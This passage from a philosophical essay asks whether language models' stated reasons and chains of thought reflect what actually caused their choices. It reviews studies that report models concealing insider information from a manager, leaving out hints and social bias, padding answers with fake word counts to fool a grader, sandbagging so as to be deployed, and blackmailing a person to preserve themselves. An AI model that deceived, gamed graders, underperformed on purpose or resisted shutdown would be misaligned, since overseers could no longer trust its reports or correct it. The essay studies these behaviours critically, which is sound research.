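*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) defends the opposite view with an example. Herbert, a personnel manager, wants to keep an applicant called April on his shortlist, but the company's software recommends excluding her. If he can't find out why, either choice would be arbitrary. He needs to know the software's reasons so that he can tell whether it took into account something he had missed, relied on something false or gave some fact too much weight.

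For Baum and colleagues, a person's motivating reason is a consideration that the person thinks counts in favour of what they do. It need not be true, so someone can eat spinach for its iron even if spinach is a poor source of iron. They extend this idea to software by dropping the requirement of awareness and counting information as a reason if it plays the right kind of role in producing the recommendation. They also say that a proper explanation must give the information that actually contributed, rather than a confabulation.

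When researchers cannot follow the original system, some suggest building a simpler one that behaves like it in similar cases and using that to identify the reasons. They give the example of a system that classified a picture as a wolf because there was snow in it. The explanation is useful because it shows that the system relied on an irrelevant feature.

This account needs some limit on which causes count as reasons. In the last section, the word "greyish" changed Qwen's judgment about whether a man was outdoors. The word was information in the input and it affected the output, but it would be odd to say that the model took the colour of a building as a reason to think the man was outside. Snow in a picture, by contrast, is some evidence of a wolf if wolves usually appear in snow. Baum and colleagues describe reasoning as a disposition to move from certain premises to certain conclusions,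 so they could say that a reason has to have a systematic effect, which would exclude a quirk that affects one sentence.

Varying the case can help show whether a model treats a feature as a reason or merely reacts to it. Suppose hiring software marks April down for a two-year gap in her work history. If the software treats the gap as a reason to doubt her experience, a longer gap should usually count for more, and the gap should count for less if there is evidence that she was doing similar work abroad. If the software subtracts the same amount whatever she was doing, it is responding to the gap itself rather than to what the gap is supposed to show about her experience.

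Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts a much looser link between an explanation and the internal process. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli thinks a machine's decisions can often be explained this way, even if the explanation is highly idealized, so long as it reliably predicts what the machine does.

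One of his arguments is that such explanations are good enough for people's decisions. When a council bans tall buildings to protect a park, people accept that explanation without scans of the councillors' brains. A few beliefs and aims are easier to understand than a complete account of the mechanism, and if they predict what the council will do next, that is evidence that the council really acted on them. He also mentions a tool that estimates whether offenders will reoffend. It uses 137 variables, but researchers found they could predict its scores from little more than a person's age and number of previous convictions.

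*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison with people, arguing that AI and human decision-making are not equally opaque. The comparison has another weakness when a model explains itself. Zerilli discusses systems that sort cases into categories, and he assumes they are too simple to have deceptive motives. Outside interpreters explain these systems, and they can keep revising their explanations until they fit the behaviour. A language model writes its own explanation, and the hint experiments showed that it may leave out what changed its answer.

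He is also mainly concerned with whether a decision was justified. A prisoner who knows that his age and convictions produced a high score has something to challenge, even if he knows nothing about the other variables. The neighbour, however, wants to know what kind of man the shopkeeper is, and an idealized account that predicts his prices equally well whether he is honest or prudent would not help her.

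*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, also defends explaining what AI systems do by the systems' own practical reasons. It starts from the fact that people use these systems because they work so well. The argument makes sense for software that reliably responds to the relevant facts, but good results alone don't show which of several possible reasons produced them.

One of Shkolnikov's experiments shows how something can influence a model without being its reason. He had the models play a trading system that had bought shares after a secret tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether it had received inside information. In some versions, the prompt gave the system the objective of maximising quarterly returns. That objective suggests an obvious maxim: "I conceal the tip, in order to keep the profit, because high returns are my objective."

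A model acting on this maxim should become less willing to conceal the tip if concealing it would forfeit the profit. Shkolnikov reversed the rules so that it did, but the objective still made concealment more likely. For Gemma, with positively worded questions, the objective raised the rate of concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the profit and by 3 points when it forfeited the profit. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The objective affected what the models did, but apparently not because they were pursuing it as an end. Perhaps talk of maximising returns made them write like a ruthless trader, whether or not concealment protected the profit.

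Another possible explanation is that the models misunderstood the rules about profit, since they did poorly on questions that tested this. A person who misread the rules might also conceal the tip, hoping to keep his gains. Shkolnikov therefore treats the comparison as exploratory.

He found a clearer effect when he varied what the manager knew. The models favoured concealment more when she was unaware of the tip than when she already knew about it, by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. We would expect this if the models were partly aiming to mislead her. But the effect was mostly confined to positively worded questions, and fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen with negatively worded ones. A principle about deceiving managers therefore cannot fully explain the models' answers.

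Graff could accept all of this and still deny that the models had reasons, since a disposition to conceal something from people who don't know it doesn't amount to a view about the reasons for concealing it. An investigator who uses "maxim" in the thin sense doesn't have to settle that dispute, but she still has to show that the consideration in the model's explanation affects its choices in the way the explanation implies. A trace of the model's internal activity can show that something had an effect without showing that the effect was the one the explanation implies.

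## Checking whether the errors favour a nobler reason

When a model gives the wrong reason for what it did, we can check whether that reason is nobler than the real one. Kant expected people who misjudge their maxims to credit themselves with a nobler motive than they had, because self-love makes them want to think well of themselves. Language models could err in the same direction even without self-love, because of two features of how companies build them.

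One is that models imitate the human writing they learn from, in which people often justify themselves in flattering terms. A model trained on thousands of managers' claims that they hired the best-qualified applicant may say the same about its own choice, whether or not qualifications decided it.

The other is the training that follows, in which people or other models rate a model's answers and the highly rated ones become more likely. The raters see the explanation but not what caused the decision. If they prefer "I compared their experience" to "I favoured the woman", the model learns to give the first explanation even when the second is true.

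### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether models' errors favour nobler reasons requires comparing how often their explanations omit discreditable influences with how often they omit neutral ones of equal effect. Examples of models omitting bad reasons are not enough, because models omit harmless influences too.

Suppose a hiring model is 10 percentage points less likely to recommend applicants if they are over 50, and also 10 points less likely if their CVs use an unusual font. If its explanations omit age in 95% of the cases where age mattered, but omit the font in only 60% of the cases where the font mattered, something about age in particular seems to be causing the extra omissions. If they omit each 95% of the time, the model is probably just bad at reporting influences of this kind.

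The neutral influence also has to be something that people wouldn't normally offer as a reason. Comparing age with work experience would be unfair, because people cite experience whether or not it affected them.

### Explanations that leave out social bias

In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues measured what caused models' answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

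The main experiment tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models, on 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about pairs of people. GPT-4o also listed the features of each question, such as what the people were doing or how rich they were, and rewrote the question with each feature removed or swapped. From 50 answers to each version, the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the answers and how often the explanations implied that it had.

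The two GPT models' explanations consistently cited what the people in a question were doing and left out their social identity, regardless of how much either affected the answer. Claude's explanations showed no clear pattern. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say which man is generally incompetent or that it cannot tell. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03.

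This looks like the error Kant described, but the influence that GPT-4o left out was partly respectable. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that both men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made it more cautious, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. GPT-3.5's explanations left out the same influence, but they also hid a bias. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one.

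The researchers also found omissions that had nothing to do with morality. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations cited was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude, compared with 0.56 and 0.62 on the questions about social bias, though the margins of error overlap. In one medical question, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than anything else. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which mattered much less, and never mentioned her mental state, though even a doctor who wanted to look good would have no reason to hide its influence.

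Both sets of results fit a model that cites the reasons people normally give. The model may leave out social identity because it is a discreditable reason or because people rarely give it as a reason, and the study cannot show which. Incidental details such as time and place would have been a useful comparison, but they had little effect on the answers, so the model had little influence to report.

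*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched automatically for influences that seven models did not mention in three decision tasks. It found gender and race, but also fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and the formality of the writing. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that protected characteristics were not the source of most misleading explanations. These results suggest that models fail to report many kinds of influence, though neither study compares discreditable influences with neutral ones of equal effect.

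### Hints that look like cheating

The experiments with hints allow a more direct comparison between wrongdoing and something neutral. One of Young's hints gave the answer that an automatic grading system expected. Another gave the answer in a metadata tag, without suggesting that anyone had obtained it improperly. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then searched the reasoning and the visible answers separately for keywords. All the rates below are for cases in which the model followed the hint.

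| Hint | Acknowledged in the chain of thought (model as judge) | Acknowledged in the chain of thought (phrase search first) | Keywords in the reasoning but not in the visible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| Answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| Metadata tag | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |

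By both measures of the chain of thought, the models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than the neutral tag. This is the opposite of what Kant's view would lead us to expect. Young suggests that companies may have trained the models to point out ethical violations, and that deferring to a professor or an earlier answer may conflict with training to reason independently. If so, training affects which influences a model leaves out, and these may not be the ones people would find most shameful.

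There are more ordinary explanations too. The hint about the stolen key explicitly told the model to use the information, which would make it more likely to discuss the hint. Someone else had stolen the key, so the model could mention it without admitting to the theft. The hints also differed in how strongly they influenced the models.

The visible answers slightly support the opposite conclusion. When the reasoning mentioned the influence, the answers left out the stolen key somewhat more often than the tag. But this could be due to the choice of keywords, since those for the tag included "source", a common word that could appear in an answer for other reasons. Also, among the models with the largest gaps, most of the answers Young examined were a single letter, which leaves out every influence equally.

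A few answers also made the model's reason look better than it was. In a question about diabetic patients with catheters, Step-3.5-Flash attributed its choice to "the provided answer key" but left out that someone had obtained the key without authorisation. On the same question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, but its answer chose another and defended it by arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine. That argument was not in its reasoning. The answer made it look as if the model had relied on medical knowledge when it had followed a hint.

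Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A vain student might do much the same, blaming a bad tip for his mistakes and taking credit for an answer he got from a good one. But a model might also discuss a harmful hint because it conflicts with the model's reasoning, and rarely mention a hint that agrees with it.

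*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) comes closer to comparing influences of equal strength. Models followed hints that appealed to an authority 40.9% of the time and hints that appealed to the user's wishes 45.5% of the time. They acknowledged the appeals to authority in 71.8% of cases, but the appeals to the user's wishes in only 43.6%. A bias towards nobler reasons would produce this difference, since following an authority sounds better than trying to please the user. However, models acknowledged neutral metadata hints even less often (40.0%), though they followed those only 15.5% of the time. The acknowledgement rates also appear to include responses in which the hint had no effect.

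These results do not establish that models generally hide discreditable influences. The best evidence that they do is that the GPT models did not mention social identity, while the best evidence against it is the frequent mention of the stolen key. No study here properly matches discreditable influences with other influences.

### Moral language without evidence of causes

Other studies examine only what models write. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about stealing food. They asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. Another model then classified more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through following society's rules (stage 4), to universal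 ethical principles (stage 6).

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses. As a rough comparison, the paper puts about 20% of human reasoning at those stages and half at stage 4. The average stage varied little between dilemmas (5.28 to 5.61) or types of prompt (5.20 to 5.61), and the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00.

These figures measure the models' wording, not what caused their choices. They still matter here because if a model's explanations cite high principles in almost every case, the false ones will usually give a nobler reason than the real one. The model's errors would then look like the ones Kant described, even if it had no tendency to replace bad reasons with good ones. A shopkeeper who always explained his conduct with "because it was right" would give the same impression, even if he had never considered his motives.

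Kasat and colleagues also report that some models gave stage 5 or 6 arguments for choices that better fitted stage 3 or 4. This is harder to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasoning, and people can defend the same choice with reasoning from different stages. The researchers acknowledge another problem, that the highest stages resemble what training rewards. The models they used as judges had similar training, so they may have favoured the same language.

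*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral grounds that people and models gave for their verdicts on 500 short cases. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, but often gave different grounds.

The clearest difference was in cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty. People most often classified the excuse as irrelevant (37.9%), whereas those three models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one case, someone is asked about paying at a toll booth and says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong.

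In everyday cases, the three models also cited respect more often than people did (25.7% of the principles they gave, compared with 18.4%), and cited promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. The models seem quicker to moralise, but respect is not a nobler reason than keeping a promise. Machidon and colleagues state that they compared the reasons given, not the causes of the verdicts. The people's reasons were self-reported too, so the differences do not show who was mistaken about their own reasons.

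### When a model admits to a bad reason

In the earlier example of 200 shopkeepers, the unflattering answer was better evidence because few honest shopkeepers gave it. A model's admission of a bad reason likewise deserves extra trust if the model rarely admits to bad reasons it did not act on. An admission in reply to an accusation deserves less trust, because models readily agree with what users suggest.

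OpenAI has tried to train models to make such admissions. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that could write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step to training 25% of the time.

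In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a supposed word count after each sentence, apparently to fool the grader model. In its confession, the model admitted that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all its answers, not of its violations. With 44 unconfessed violations in 1,000 answers, the model would have failed to confess 44% of its violations if there were 100 in total, but only 10% if there were 440. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some tests of hacking the model confessed to nearly 90% of its violations.

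Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to a tip line on which a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for cheating. They expect honest confessions because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. A model that cheated on a programming test can simply show how. In one experiment, a weak judge scored a model's answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply.

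However, rewarding confessions may remove what makes an admission more credible than a flattering claim. Suppose the town paid shopkeepers a shilling for each selfish motive they admitted. Some might admit to motives they didn't have, and the neighbour would learn less from each admission. How much we learn from a model's confession likewise depends on how often it confesses falsely. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 answers and confesses to 90 of them. If it also confesses after 9 of the other 900 answers, 91% of its confessions are true, but if it confesses after 90 of those 900, only half are.

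OpenAI rewards confessions for accuracy, so false admissions should earn less. Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference to confessions when the model had behaved well, which suggests that false confessions did not become much more common. But the judge has no conclusive evidence of what the model did. It scores how well the confession supports its claims, and an answer is usually much better evidence that the model broke a rule than of why it did.

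This matters in tests of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Most of its apparent failures to confess were borderline cases, in which it admitted submitting wrong answers (the deed, in Mandle's terms) but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold (the end). A monitor that read confessions was often worse than one that read the chain of thought at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer.

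A rewarded confession can therefore be good evidence that a model broke a rule, particularly if it points to something others can check. If the model also gives a motive, that motive is not more credible for being unflattering, because the model may have learned which motives a judge finds convincing.

### Self-love and training incentives

Self-love and training can both favour a reason because it is appealing, whether or not it is true. But self-love makes a person want to look good in his own eyes, while training rewards what pleases someone else. A flattering explanation produced by training is therefore more like telling an employer what he wants to hear than like self-deception. For example, when a model mentions a stolen answer key in its reasoning but not in its answer, the user isn't told about the key, but it is still in the text from which the model generates the answer.

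Companies can also change what they reward. OpenAI rewarded accurate confessions and got more admissions of misbehaviour. If raters preferred models that sounded ruthless, training could teach models to claim selfish reasons they did not have. The neighbour cannot redirect the shopkeeper's self-love in a comparable way.

The likeness is closer on Renz's reading of Kant, which holds that people cite their moral convictions partly because these are easiest to find. A model may similarly draw on the justifications most common in human writing. This would explain why GPT-3.5 cited the nurses' skills and not their gender, and why Claude never mentioned that the patient was alert. If this is the main source of models' errors, we should be most wary of predictable explanations, even unflattering ones.

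## Deciding what an avowal can settle

A predictable explanation is weak evidence of what caused a model's behavior, because the model would probably have given the same explanation whatever the cause. A better avowal might settle more, and there are four views of how much. It might only be evidence. It might partly make itself true, because stating a reason commits the speaker to it. A model's avowal might deserve as much trust as a person's, since people are often wrong about themselves too. Or an avowal might never settle anything, because whatever confirms it settles the question instead.

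### An avowal as evidence

If an avowal is evidence, its strength depends on how likely the agent was to make it under each maxim that could explain the act. The numbers in this example are illustrative. An investigator thinks a model is equally likely to follow a maxim of inaction (keeping the car on course when equally many people die either way) or one of putting women first. In the original pedestrian dilemma, the model keeps the car on course and says it did so because steering into people is worse than letting people die. She gives this avowal a probability of 0.9 if the model follows the maxim of inaction. She still gives it a probability of 0.8 if the model puts women first, because the avowal fits the choice as well as the real reason would and sounds better.

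She then swaps the sexes, and the model swerves. The probability of this result is 0.05 if the model's maxim is inaction, since models sometimes answer erratically, and 0.95 if its maxim is to put women first. The table shows what would happen with 2,000 such models, half of them acting on each maxim.

| | Act on inaction | Put women first | Share acting on inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
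| Give the avowal | 900 | 800 | 53% |
| Give the avowal and swerve in the swapped case | 45 | 760 | 6% |

The calculation is shorter in odds. The investigator starts at 1 to 1 and multiplies by the ratio of the two probabilities for each piece of evidence:

(0.9 / 0.8) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.059

Odds of 0.059 to 1 are a probability of about 6%. If she had run the swapped case without asking for an explanation, she would have ended up at 5%, so the avowal made almost no difference.

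Asking again would not help much. Ten independent avowals of this strength would raise the odds to 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. But if the model has a stock explanation for this kind of choice, the avowals would not be independent. It would give the same answer ten times under either maxim, and the last nine would add almost no evidence.

To learn more from avowals, the investigator needs ones that a model acting on a rival maxim would seldom make. If every model acting on inaction gave the avowal, so that the 0.9 became 1, her belief in inaction would still rise only to 56%. If instead only 20% of the models that put women first gave it, her belief would rise to 82%. She could ask for details that are hard to guess, such as how many more passengers would have to be at risk before the model swerved, and compare the answer with its choices. She should also avoid suggesting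 a motive. If she has checked the model's avowals in many similar cases, she can use that record instead of guessing the two probabilities.

Some evidence suggests that current models' statements about themselves are not very specific to the model making them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every exam subject. Across nine tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. It was 0.28 when they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general". A model's actual rates correlated more strongly still, at 0.35, with other models' predictions about themselves.

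The models also predicted better conduct for themselves than for AI agents in general, with rates about 15 percentage points lower on six tests where a high rate would be harmful. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs to be replicated. Their study measures how often models do things, not why. Still, a model that knew its own principles should be able to predict its conduct from them better than it could from a general picture of AI agents.

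No avowal of this kind could make the investigator certain, because a model acting on any rival maxim would need to have no chance of giving it. She could still be reasonably confident. If a model acting on the inaction maxim gave the avowal 90% of the time and a model acting on any rival gave it 5% of the time, one avowal would raise her confidence in the inaction maxim from 50% to 95%. She might even know the maxim, in the everyday sense, if her estimates were sound and the avowal was true.

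### An avowal as a commitment

When the shopkeeper says "I charge everyone a fair price because anything else would be cheating", he gives the neighbour evidence and also tells her what she may hold him to. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats all assertion this way, as taking on a commitment that others can ask the speaker to justify.

In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what he bought. An avowal of intention is more like the shopping list, because the speaker can make it true by acting on it.

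In *I do not cognize myself through being conscious of myself as thinking*, Khurana (2019) describes how Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle develop a similar idea. For Moran, I have authority over my beliefs and intentions because I determine them, not because I have a better view of them than anyone else. Boyle finds support for this in Kant, who distinguishes knowing what I feel, which is passive, from knowing what I think and judge, which is active.

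Khurana doubts that Kant's active self-awareness amounts to knowledge by itself. In Kant's view, being conscious of myself as thinking tells me that I exist and am active, but I also need inner experience to know what I am like. Khurana argues that in Kant's moral philosophy this gap gives us the task of shaping the self that appears in experience so that it expresses the self that thinks and wills. On this view, we come to know ourselves through our deeds, so the shopkeeper's avowal only begins his self-knowledge, and he has to complete it through the prices he later charges.

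The timing of an avowal therefore matters. Suppose he tells the neighbour on Monday that he will never cheat a child, because it would be wrong. On Tuesday a child hands him a gold coin by mistake. He is tempted, but he remembers what he said and gives the right change, so his avowal has helped to bring about the conduct it described.

His commitment may not have brought about the motive, though. If he gave the right change only because he didn't want the neighbour to think him a hypocrite, he did what he said he would do, but out of concern for his reputation. To fulfil everything he said, he would have to act for the reason he gave, not just to be consistent with what he had said.

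If the shopkeeper first offers the reason on Wednesday, saying it cannot have affected what he did on Tuesday. He may be so impressed by his own words that he deals honestly for the rest of his life. The neighbour could then become reasonably confident about how he will treat the next child, without learning any more about why he treated the last one as he did.

So commitment helps most with intentions. The shopkeeper can know what he intends by deciding what to do, and the neighbour can learn it from him if he usually keeps his word. But this doesn't make either of them certain of the shopkeeper's incentive.

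### Editing the reasoning that comes before an act

A chain of thought comes before the model's answer, so it could have the same role as Monday's avowal. To find out whether it does, researchers edit it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Later studies have built on their tests.

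In one question, 30% of the imaginary Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the second figure to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from there, got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer evidently depended on the stated reasoning, even though the correct figure was still in the question.

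Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model could answer most of the science questions without any reasoning, but it got only 28% of the algebra problems right that way, compared with 43% when it reasoned first. They point out that passing such a test doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A model can depend on its reasoning and still leave out something else that influenced its answer.

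Later work shows that the result of editing a model's reasoning is hard to interpret whether or not the answer changes. An unchanged answer might mean that the model did not use its reasoning, or that it detected the mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, faulty steps and random characters into the reasoning of nine models. The models usually still reached the right answer, helped by expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". A model that corrects an error has used the text containing it, so its unchanged answer does not show that its reasoning had no effect.

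A changed answer can also be misleading evidence that a model relied on what its reasoning said. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined decisions about whether to intervene and found that cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of them, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format. After allowing for this, the paper still found that the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable influence.

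Other edits change only the conclusion. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a navigation model whose reasoning ended in a decision to turn left because of a sign for a lift. The researchers changed the direction but not the description of the scene. They conclude from their tests that the written reasoning drives the decision that follows it, though a model that just copied the last direction mentioned would also pass this test. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted plausible but wrong arguments before 400 choices in a simulated household. The original model followed the wrong argument in 81.75% of cases, and a specially trained version did so in 28.25%.

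These results show that a model will often act on reasoning someone gives it, but not that its own reasoning usually determines its decisions. Similarly, if the shopkeeper wrote himself a note before each sale, and charged double when someone forged a note telling him to, we would know that he obeys notes. But he might still normally decide on the price before writing one.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted text. They also interrupted its normal reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately. In the median case, its preferred direction stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.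 Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) before that decision appeared.

The preference had changed six times on average before that point, so the early reasoning may well have influenced it. The sentence announcing the decision came too late to do so. An investigator who wants to know what the model acted on should therefore pay more attention to what it wrote before its preference settled than to the reason it gives when announcing its choice.

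In other cases the decision seems to form sooner. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. They reversed 7% to 79% of the decisions by altering that activity, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut models' reasoning short in tests of whether they refuse a request, and concluded that this reasoning is largely post-hoc rationalisation in current models.

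A stated reason can have little effect on a decision even when it is unflattering. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models that decided to blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Their reasoning sometimes included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers had the models rewrite their reasoning, these statements were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail. The decision seemed to come from noticing the leverage over Kyle and making a plan. A reader who trusted the confession of selfishness because it was unflattering would probably have attributed the wrong maxim to the models.

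A commitment is also supposed to be the speaker's own, and models have trouble telling whether the reasoning attributed to them is theirs. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh et al., 2026) reports that models detected edits to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and detected edits to other models' reasoning about as well. A model may therefore be as committed to a reason someone else inserted as to one it wrote itself.

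None of these experiments involved editing a moral principle, but an investigator could do so in the pedestrian dilemma by inserting "I never steer into people, whoever they are" into the model's reasoning before the swapped case. If the model swerved in 94 of 100 runs without that sentence and in 30 with it, the principle would have some influence on the model's choice when written into its reasoning.

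### Whether a model's commitment lasts

The shopkeeper's promise can affect him on Tuesday because he remembers making it. A model's avowal stays in the text for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation normally starts without it.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that nothing in a model's tools or set-up can carry out. For example, a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. The researchers sent 293 requests that could prompt such promises to four fairly small models that had no tools and no information about their set-up. In 45.9% of the replies, the models made an empty promise or claimed to have done something they had not. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, the figure was 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. Telling the small models what they could not do nearly halved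 their failures.

The requests were for things like reminders and calls from staff, but a promise to follow a principle has the same problem. If a model without memory outputs "From now on I will ignore people's sex", nothing carries that promise into the next conversation. The model may well ignore sex there, but only because its parameters already disposed it to. Similarly, if a shopkeeper forgets everything overnight but is fair by temperament, his customers can rely on his temperament but not on his promise to be fair.

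A memory tool could change this by saving the avowal and adding it to later conversations. The investigator could then delete the note and see whether the model's choices changed. But Tang and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes made a promise without using the tool it needed to keep it.

Training is another way to connect what a model says with what it does. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before. The connection also came from the researchers' training rather than from the models binding themselves by an avowal.

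### People's opacity and models' opacity

Some philosophers reply that people are no better placed. Zerilli and colleagues argue that much human judgment rests on hunches, and that people are often mistaken about their motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. Cameron Buckner makes a similar case, citing the experiment with switched photographs. On this view, it would be a double standard to ask a machine for a complete causal account of a decision, since nobody asks a doctor or a judge for one. Zerilli proposes that explanations of a machine's decisions should predict those decisions at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own.

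Uwe Peters calls this the equal opacity argument and replies to it in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022). He points out that its premise is that people are *frequently* wrong about their reasons, while its conclusion is that human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. He thinks human decisions sometimes are more transparent, because people who give a reason tend to regulate their later conduct by it.

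Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then favours someone just as inexperienced. Her colleagues will call her inconsistent rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. To avoid this, she has to start treating experience as she said she did, so the reason she gave can become true of her later decisions even if it was false of the first.

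Peters compares her with a program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. The program relies on ethnicity, but a second program explains its predictions by age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation doesn't change the first program, so the error persists until a person corrects it.

He finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In a study of political opinions, the switched views persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them. But in Argentina, switched answers did not change how people intended to vote.

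This evidence also shows the limit of Peters's reply. The participants brought their later choices into line with a false account of the first one. Their stated reasons became a better guide to those later choices but were still wrong about the first. This helps someone who wants to predict the recruiter's next decision, but not the applicant who wants to know why she rejected him.

Peters also argues that people must usually be right about their reasons, because otherwise we would accuse each other of inconsistency much more often. This argument is less convincing, since colleagues rarely see enough of a recruiter's decisions side by side to notice a pattern, and a prudent shopkeeper who claims to be honest can go for years without doing anything that contradicts his claim.

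Language models don't quite fit his contrast either. He has in mind one system that decides and another that explains without influencing the first. A language model does both, and its explanation can affect what it does later in the same conversation, whereas the recruiter will still remember next month what she told her colleagues. Peters worries that people trust stated reasons because they expect the speaker to live up to them, so a system that offers reasons in the same style invites unearned trust. The models that promised reminders they could not send are an example.

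Even if people and models were equally opaque, that would only be a reason to hold them to the same standard. It wouldn't show that either meets it. Neither can offer certainty about a maxim. Whether their avowals can give everyday knowledge, or reasonable confidence, depends on how reliable each has been, and Peters knew of no study that had compared the two kinds of explanation. We also have a practical reason to ask more of a model. The neighbour might wait years for a child with a gold coin, but an investigator can run a changed case on a model in seconds, and it is fair to use that evidence.

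### Whether the test does all the work

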